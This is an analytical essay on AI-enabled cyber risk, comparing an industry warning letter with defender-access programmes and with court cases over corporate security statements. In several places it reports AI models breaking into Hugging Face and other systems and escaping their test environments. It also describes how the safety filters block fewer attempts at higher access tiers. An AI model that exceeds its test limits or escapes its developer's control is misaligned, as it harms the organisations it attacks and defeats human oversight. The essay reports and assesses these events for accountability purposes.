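*'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, a Reuters report published by CNA, said the statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard advice. The agencies also weren't wholly independent of the developers, since Anthropic had been discussing its model's hacking abilities with American officials. But at least one government had its own measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

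There was also evidence from real attacks. SiliconANGLE describes an 18 August advisory from three American agencies about attackers who used AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers made by Siemens. CyberScoop reports that three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, jointly concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The general warning is well supported, but the deadline of a few months is a forecast, and the signatories published no data to support it.

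### Did it change the subject?

OpenAI published the letter the same week that OpenAI and METR reported on the Hugging Face breach, which the letter doesn't mention. The letter attributes the coming danger to models "around the world" and to old weaknesses in everybody's systems. The signatories don't ask AI developers to contain the agents they test, disclose their own incidents promptly, or delay a model that defenders aren't ready for. The closest they come is the line about traceable agents and continuous monitoring.

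Readers of the letter alone would therefore not learn that models built by several signatories had themselves carried out some of the summer's AI-enabled attacks. The signatories also call on developers to share "credible threat assessments" with governments and security partners, while Google still hadn't made its three cases public.

Gallagher, whose own company also sells security, told SiliconANGLE that an AI developer that warns of disaster while shipping more capable models looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." The comparison unfairly implies that developers intend harm, but it is right that they can profit from the danger they help create. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that in late July Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the model that had just broken into Hugging Face. Chris Lehane,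 also of OpenAI, argued in an interview for Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader* that attackers would use open-source models and that defenders would need "really superior models," which OpenAI sells, to fend them off.

The case for a deliberate diversion is weaker. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the Hugging Face breach openly in *The Defender's Window*, where he made the same argument under his own name. Hugging Face also signed the letter, and it had little reason to help the company that attacked it change the subject. Gathering more than 100 corporate signatures takes time, so the dates may have coincided by chance, though OpenAI could have changed the date of the letter.

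The Five Eyes agencies didn't ask anything specific of AI developers either, so the omission may be normal in advice to defenders. But the agencies wrote a month before the Hugging Face breach, while the letter's signatories wrote a month after it.

If OpenAI hoped to change the subject, it failed. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) opened with models that had escaped their test environments. *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (Irish Times, 2026), a New York Times report, presented the letter as a sign of doubt about whether the companies could control their models. The letter's warning is sound, but its list of remedies is lopsided, and the signatories could have fixed that by adding a paragraph about themselves.

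### How early access works

Several of the requests amount to giving defenders better AI sooner. Anthropic set out its version on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations whose software is very widely used, including AWS, Google, Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations also got access. All these organisations search their own code, confirm which flaws are real, and write and release patches.

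The head start helps only if those patches reach users before attackers get an equally good model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have one within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Fixing flaws has proved harder than finding them. By 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75, or 14%. That is an early figure, because most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows for repairs. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

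By October, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's scanning had found another 5,500. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or roughly one for every 14 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws and many flaws are minor, so the backlog is smaller than that ratio suggests. The figures also come from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the real impact is at least five times higher, but nobody outside the company can check this.

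On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme and created three tiers of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers differ in how much the filters around a model let through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations at each level:

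| Access | Attempts the filters blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team (authorised simulated attacks) | 0 | 34 |

The highest tier, Specialized, has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the tier's members. Existing Glasswing members move into it, so AWS, Google and Microsoft keep the least restricted access.

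Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, which is the best argument for these programmes. The early members benefit more because they can repair their products before competitors outside the programme. AWS, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Mythos Preview through their clouds. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

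Anthropic gains customers. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations, then set a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) read and $125 per million written. A partner would pay $3,750 to have the model read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million. That is cheap for a bank and probably for most utilities. Paying people to deal with what the model finds costs more.

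Defenders outside the US, such as hospitals, could also lose an AI model they rely on because of a US government decision. According to CNA's June report, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos models, and Anthropic had to disable a version of Mythos as a result.

### What the signatories did next

OpenAI acted first. Alongside the letter, it had offered subsidised access to Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and a way for companies to test their defences with authorised partners. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for water utilities, electricity operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. It also started a pilot with a body that shares threat information among American state and local governments.

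The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the sum isn't cash and that OpenAI hasn't published a list price to measure the discount against. The programme also puts OpenAI's models inside utilities that may later become paying customers. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months, by about March 2027. To meet that target alone, the 2,000 organisations already approved for Daybreak would each have to use $500,000 worth, so OpenAI will miss it unless it enrols many more.

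Small utilities may struggle to use the help. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many need more staff who understand the physical equipment. OpenAI's offer of training and hands-on support partly meets that need, but it doesn't pay for a permanent engineer.

Anthropic followed in October with the new tiers, free scanning for open-source projects, and a programme that sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that its efforts "haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk," which a company that only wanted publicity would probably have left out. Its offer of $35 million in credits for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, came before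 the letter and so isn't a response to it.

Microsoft, Google and AWS all launched AI security products in October and November. These fit the letter's request to make AI-powered defence available, but the companies had commercial reasons to launch them anyway. The letter doesn't require signatories to report their actions, so a signatory's silence is poor evidence that it has done nothing.

The letter probably contributed little to changes in how developers test their own models, since the break-ins had already prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to act.

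### The four questions for the signatories

1. Whose risk does the letter describe? The threat from attackers and the exposure of everybody else, especially hospitals and utilities. The signatories hardly mention the risk from their own models and tests.

2. What do the signatories gain if people believe it? AI developers and security vendors gain customers, and AI developers also gain a reason for governments to fund and widen access to their models. None of the requests to governments is for rules on building models, which suits Amazon's preference for light regulation. Banks and other customers mostly gain better protection.

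3. What can an outsider check? Government budgets, enrolment in access programmes, published patches, and whether defenders use OpenAI's $1 billion by March 2027. Whether a signatory has fixed its own worst weaknesses is out of sight.

4. Does the evidence show a match, a partial match, a gap, or nothing checkable? For OpenAI and Anthropic, a partial match, because they put resources behind their requests but have shown little yet about how much safer the recipients are. For Microsoft, Google and Amazon, nothing checkable, since they promised nothing specific.

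## Court cases that tested security statements against internal practice

A court can order a company to hand over emails, presentations and test results that outsiders normally can't see. No security executive at Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Meta seems to have faced a court case over a statement about AI. The closest cases involve a software company's website, a breach that Uber's security chief hid, and a security chief whom Meta fired.

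### What SolarWinds told its customers

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software that businesses and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In late 2020 some customers discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had inserted malicious code into the software. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and Timothy Brown, who had led its security before the attack and later became its CISO. This was the first time the SEC had sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

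The SEC's best evidence was the Security Statement, a page SolarWinds had written for customers on its website. The company claimed there that it enforced complex passwords and gave staff access to sensitive data only on a need-to-know, least-privilege basis.

The SEC contrasted these claims with what employees had written to each other. In 2018 an engineer warned that the company's remote access was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything before SolarWinds noticed. In a presentation that year, Brown said the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state." The following year he called access to critical systems "inappropriate." The SEC also alleged that the password for a server that distributed software to customers was "solarwinds123."

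### What counted as puffery

To win a fraud case like this one, the SEC has to prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact, that a reasonable investor would have cared about it, and that the defendant acted knowingly, recklessly or, for some charges, just carelessly. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer decided which of the SEC's claims could continue. A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so he was not deciding whether SolarWinds had lied.

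| What SolarWinds or Brown published | Where | Could the claim continue? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access follows need-to-know and least privilege | Security Statement | Yes | A specific claim that the alleged internal documents contradicted |
| Staff must use complex passwords | Security Statement | Yes | The same |
| The company cares about security and has sound processes | Press releases, blog posts, podcasts | No | Puffery, too general for an investor to rely on |
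| Hackers might breach the company | Filings with the SEC | No | The warnings were plain enough |
| Hackers have breached the company | Announcements to investors in December 2020 | No | Not misleading, given what the company knew then |

The judge also rejected the SEC's argument that cybersecurity is one of the "internal accounting controls" that the law requires of public companies, as Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains. Under his ruling, the SEC could not use that law to punish a company for weak security, but it could still pursue a company for describing weak security as strong.

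Both surviving claims can be checked against facts, unlike a claim about how much a company cares about security. For example, somebody can count the employees who have administrator rights their jobs don't require.

The page was meant for customers, but that didn't help SolarWinds at this stage, because the page stayed up after the company listed its shares and investors could read it too. Morrison Foerster points out that SolarWinds published it nearly a year before the listing, when the company had no public investors to deceive.

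The judge let the SEC pursue its claim that Brown had taken part in a fraudulent scheme, partly because he had allegedly circulated and promoted the Security Statement, Mondaq reports. According to Morrison Foerster, he hadn't drafted it, although the SEC's complaint alleged that he had a large part in it. An executive who sends a customer a link to the company's security page may therefore be taking some responsibility for what is on it.

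### The case the SEC dropped

In April 2025, after each side had seen the other's evidence, SolarWinds asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. SolarWinds wrote in its motion that the SEC now admitted the company "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies," according to *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (MLex, 2025). Two months later, the SEC was still alleging "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" and asking for a trial, according to *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit* (Corso, 2025).

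Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and gives 1,900 of them exactly the access they need. It routinely follows its policy, but the other 100 have excess access that an attacker could use. Whether "we apply least privilege" is false depends on who those 100 are, what they can reach and how long the company has known, which are questions for a trial.

The case never went to trial. In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement, subject to the commissioners' approval, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice," meaning that it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites only the July 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion as reasons for the dismissal, and misdates the ruling by a year in one place. The agency's public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and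 Timothy G. Brown* (2025), adds that the decision to dismiss "does not necessarily reflect" its position on other cases.

The most famous American case about whether a company's security statements matched its practice ended without settling the question. The claim that the SEC conceded that they did comes from the defendants and their lawyers.

The internal documents deserve more caution than they got in 2023. Security staff routinely write about weaknesses, often to get a budget for fixing them, so a slide that calls the company vulnerable may mean that the security chief is doing the job properly. The same caution applies to leaked memos about AI incidents. A memo shows what someone was worried about, but finding out how bad things were usually takes more records and some testimony.

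### Which statements about AI could a court test?

Engelmayer treated the press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery because of their content, not their format. By that reasoning, a security executive who gives a precise false figure on a podcast is more exposed to liability than one who makes only general statements of commitment in a formal report.

By that standard, a few of the statements in earlier sections are specific enough to test:

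- Charlie Bell's claim, in a blog post, that Microsoft doesn't permit agents it can't monitor. One unmonitored agent that the company knew about and left running would contradict it.
- Stephen Schmidt's claim that Amazon traces every agent's action to a person. Logs would confirm or refute it.
- Heather Adkins's claim that Gemini stopped in all three break-ins. The transcripts exist, and a court could ask for them.

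Most of the other statements would probably fail this test. Schmidt's remark about "societal impact" describes a motive, Amy Herzog's optimism about AI for defenders is an opinion, and her "500% increase" has no unit. Sandra Joyce's forecast that mass attacks would come "very, very soon" gives no date after which it would be false.

A false statement also has to matter to investors. SolarWinds sold software that runs deep in its customers' networks, so its own security was central to its business. A shareholder valuing Amazon or Google might reasonably not care whether one remark about agent logs was true. Such a remark matters more if it is about a control the company sells, as AWS does with agent identities, and customers buy that control because they believe the company relies on it too.

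One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and another might decide differently which statements people can sue over. Security executives speak about AI mostly in blog posts, interviews and keynotes. They have little legal reason to be exact there, because much of what they say could probably be wrong without anyone being able to sue over it. A listener can ask which internal record would show that a statement is false, and if no record would, the statement claims little.

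### Sullivan and the hidden breach

Joseph Sullivan's case is about what he concealed as Uber's chief security officer. In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating Uber's data security after a breach. Sullivan gave the FTC sworn testimony that November. About ten days later, hackers told Uber that they had carried out a new breach of its data.

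Hackers copied the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, though they had broken in without permission. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements containing the false claim that they had taken no data. The FTC did not learn of the breach until a year later, when new management at Uber disclosed it.

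A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively hiding it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, so there was no felony to hide. The appeal judges disagreed, finding that the bug bounty label and the agreements did not undo any illegality (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025). They amended the opinion and refused a rehearing in November 2025 (Ninth Circuit, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025).

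Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the jury had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding, as he says two other appeals courts would require. The docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) listed his petition for the justices' conference of 25 June 2026.

The ruling applies poorly to most of the silence described in earlier sections. Sullivan's silence became a crime because there was an open investigation and he took steps to keep the breach out of it. Google waited about seven weeks to confirm Gemini's break-ins, but it says it notified the authorities, and there is no public sign that it hid anything from an agency that was asking.

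### Baig's suit against Meta

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, claims that he reported problems and lost his job for it. He sued Meta in September 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*, sets out the allegations. Soon after joining in 2021, Baig says, he ran a simulated attack and found that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and "could move or steal such data without detection or audit trail." In October 2022 he told senior leaders that WhatsApp:

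- had no full list of the user data it collected
- didn't know all the places where it stored that data
- let engineers see it without a business reason
- didn't monitor who looked at it
- had no round-the-clock team to detect breaches
- was failing to prevent the takeover of about 100,000 users' accounts a day.

He believed these failures broke a 2020 privacy order from the FTC and might amount to securities fraud. He says managers then marked down his performance and undermined his projects for two years. His most serious allegation, if he can prove it, is that Meta's central security team falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix the risk of data theft.

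Meta fired Baig in February 2025, less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC and one month after he told the company about a retaliation complaint to the Labor Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). The timing supports his case but doesn't prove it, because the dispute over his performance had been going on for much longer.

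Meta denies all of Baig's allegations. A spokesperson called his suit a "familiar playbook in which a former employee is dismissed for poor performance" and then makes distorted claims, as Hindustan Times' *Who is Attaullah Baig?* reports. The newspaper also notes that Baig doesn't allege that anyone stole user data through the access he complained about.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the former WhatsApp security head's suit but let him try again. He hadn't adequately alleged that he had reported violations of the SEC's disclosure rules, or the elements of fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). By October he was on his fourth version, which Meta asked the court to dismiss for good, arguing that he still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp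 Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the court ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim, finding it plausible that they knew or suspected that he had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

A verdict may not settle how good WhatsApp's security was. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Baig is suing, protects an employee who *reasonably believes* that the company is defrauding shareholders, so he could win even if the security was better than he thought. He could also lose even if it was very poor, provided Meta proves that it would have fired him anyway. The evidence may be more useful to outsiders than the verdict. If the case continues, both sides can demand each other's documents, and some of them could become public.

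### What the law now requires

Baig had to frame a complaint about data access as a complaint about shareholders to bring it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a connection to shareholders. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frontier safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

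The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law covers a company's claim that its models could never help anyone build a biological weapon, but almost certainly not a claim that its office agents never delete the wrong file.

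The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. AWS takes in about that much every three minutes, so any deterrence would have to come mainly from public embarrassment.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Reports to journalists aren't covered. Large developers must offer an anonymous way to report these problems internally. These rules would help someone who found that a company had skipped its tests for weapons, but they wouldn't have helped Baig, whose complaint was about people's data, or an Amazon engineer worried that a coding tool had too much access.

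The SEC's rule on cyber incidents, adopted in 2023, requires a public company to announce a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The deadline depends on when the company makes that decision, not when it discovers the incident, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. For example, a company that finds a breach on 1 June and reasonably needs until Friday 12 June to decide that it is material has until 18 June to tell investors, 17 days after finding the breach.

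Neither law would clearly have required Google to announce Gemini's break-ins. The SEC's rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data, and these systems belonged to other people. The incidents must also matter to the company's investors, and three break-ins without reported damage probably don't. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Any report would go to that office rather than the public, and the office's yearly summaries, starting in 2027, will be anonymous.

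The FTC can reach further, because it can act against claims that mislead consumers without having to prove intent to deceive. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. It had already been going for weeks, according to Axios, and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, and the agency may never bring a case. But security executives at the labs under investigation are now in a different position. They can usually keep quiet about a failed test legally, but they could face charges like Sullivan's if they hid one from the agency.

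### Careful, vague or silent

The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a good reason not to tell specific lies, but it also gives them almost as good a reason to avoid making specific statements at all.

In a hypothetical example, an honest company can win $5 million of business by advertising that it limits every agent to the access its job requires, or $3 million by saying only that it takes agent security seriously. A lawsuit over the specific claim would cost it $50 million in fees and bad publicity, even if it won. If the chance of a suit is 2%, the expected cost is $1 million, so the specific claim is still worth more, at $4 million. A dishonest rival faces a 10% chance of a suit costing $100 million, an expected cost of $10 million, so it sticks to the vague claim and customers can tell the two companies apart.

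If the honest company's chance of being sued rises to 5%, the specific claim is worth only $2.5 million, so the honest company makes a vague claim too. Neither company is lying, but customers learn nothing. A legal system in which honest companies are often sued can therefore leave the public worse informed than one with slightly fewer, better-targeted lawsuits.

The SolarWinds case supports this worry. The SEC spent about two years investigating and two more litigating before it dropped the case. Serrin Turner, one of Brown's lawyers, told Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, that Brown had a heart attack on the day he learned of the charges. Turner also says that legal departments are now considering whether to supervise what security staff write to each other. He has helped companies set this up, but warns that too much supervision would discourage people from being candid.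 Turner was paid to defend SolarWinds and is not a neutral judge of the SEC, but he has no obvious reason to invent this effect on his other clients.

If he is right, the damage extends to internal records as well as public statements. The SEC could build a case only because engineers had written down their concerns. If lawyers train engineers to stop, the records will be less candid, and courts will learn less from them. So will the company's own managers, who need to hear bad news. Amazon's briefing note about outages, from which someone reportedly deleted a reference to AI, may be an example.

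Surveys suggest that pressure to keep quiet is common, though they can't show that liability causes it. Oxford Economics surveyed 500 security chiefs and 100 board members for the 2025 *CISO Report* from Splunk, a security software company. Of the security chiefs, 21% said they had been pressured not to report a compliance problem, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their employer ignored its compliance duties. In the *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* from Bitdefender, another security vendor, 58% of about 1,200 IT and security staff in six countries said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed they should report it, up from 42% in a smaller survey in 2023. None of these figures is about AI models. Both sponsors also benefit from alarming numbers because they sell security products, and saying you would blow the whistle is much easier than doing it.

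The evidence that liability makes executives more careful is weaker. Royal Hansen's caution about AI malware in his testimony to Congress might be an example, but Joyce was just as cautious in an ordinary blog post, so both may simply be careful people.

Sullivan's conviction gives security chiefs a reason to resist when a boss wants to conceal a breach, since they may be the ones who end up in court. That is probably a stronger personal incentive than a bonus tied to security, which can reward an executive for good news whether or not it is accurate. Punishing false statements, by contrast, has no such effect on an executive who says nothing and little effect on one who speaks in generalities.

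A duty to publish particular facts deals with silence better. SB 53 goes some way towards this, because large developers must publish a framework and can't avoid the ban on misdescribing it by not having one. But they still write the framework themselves. If a company promises review by an "appropriate governance function", almost any committee would qualify, and the attorney general would struggle to show otherwise. If the law required each developer to name the official who approved a release and give the date of the last test before it, an executive couldn't comply with a vague answer, and a false one would be easy to prove.
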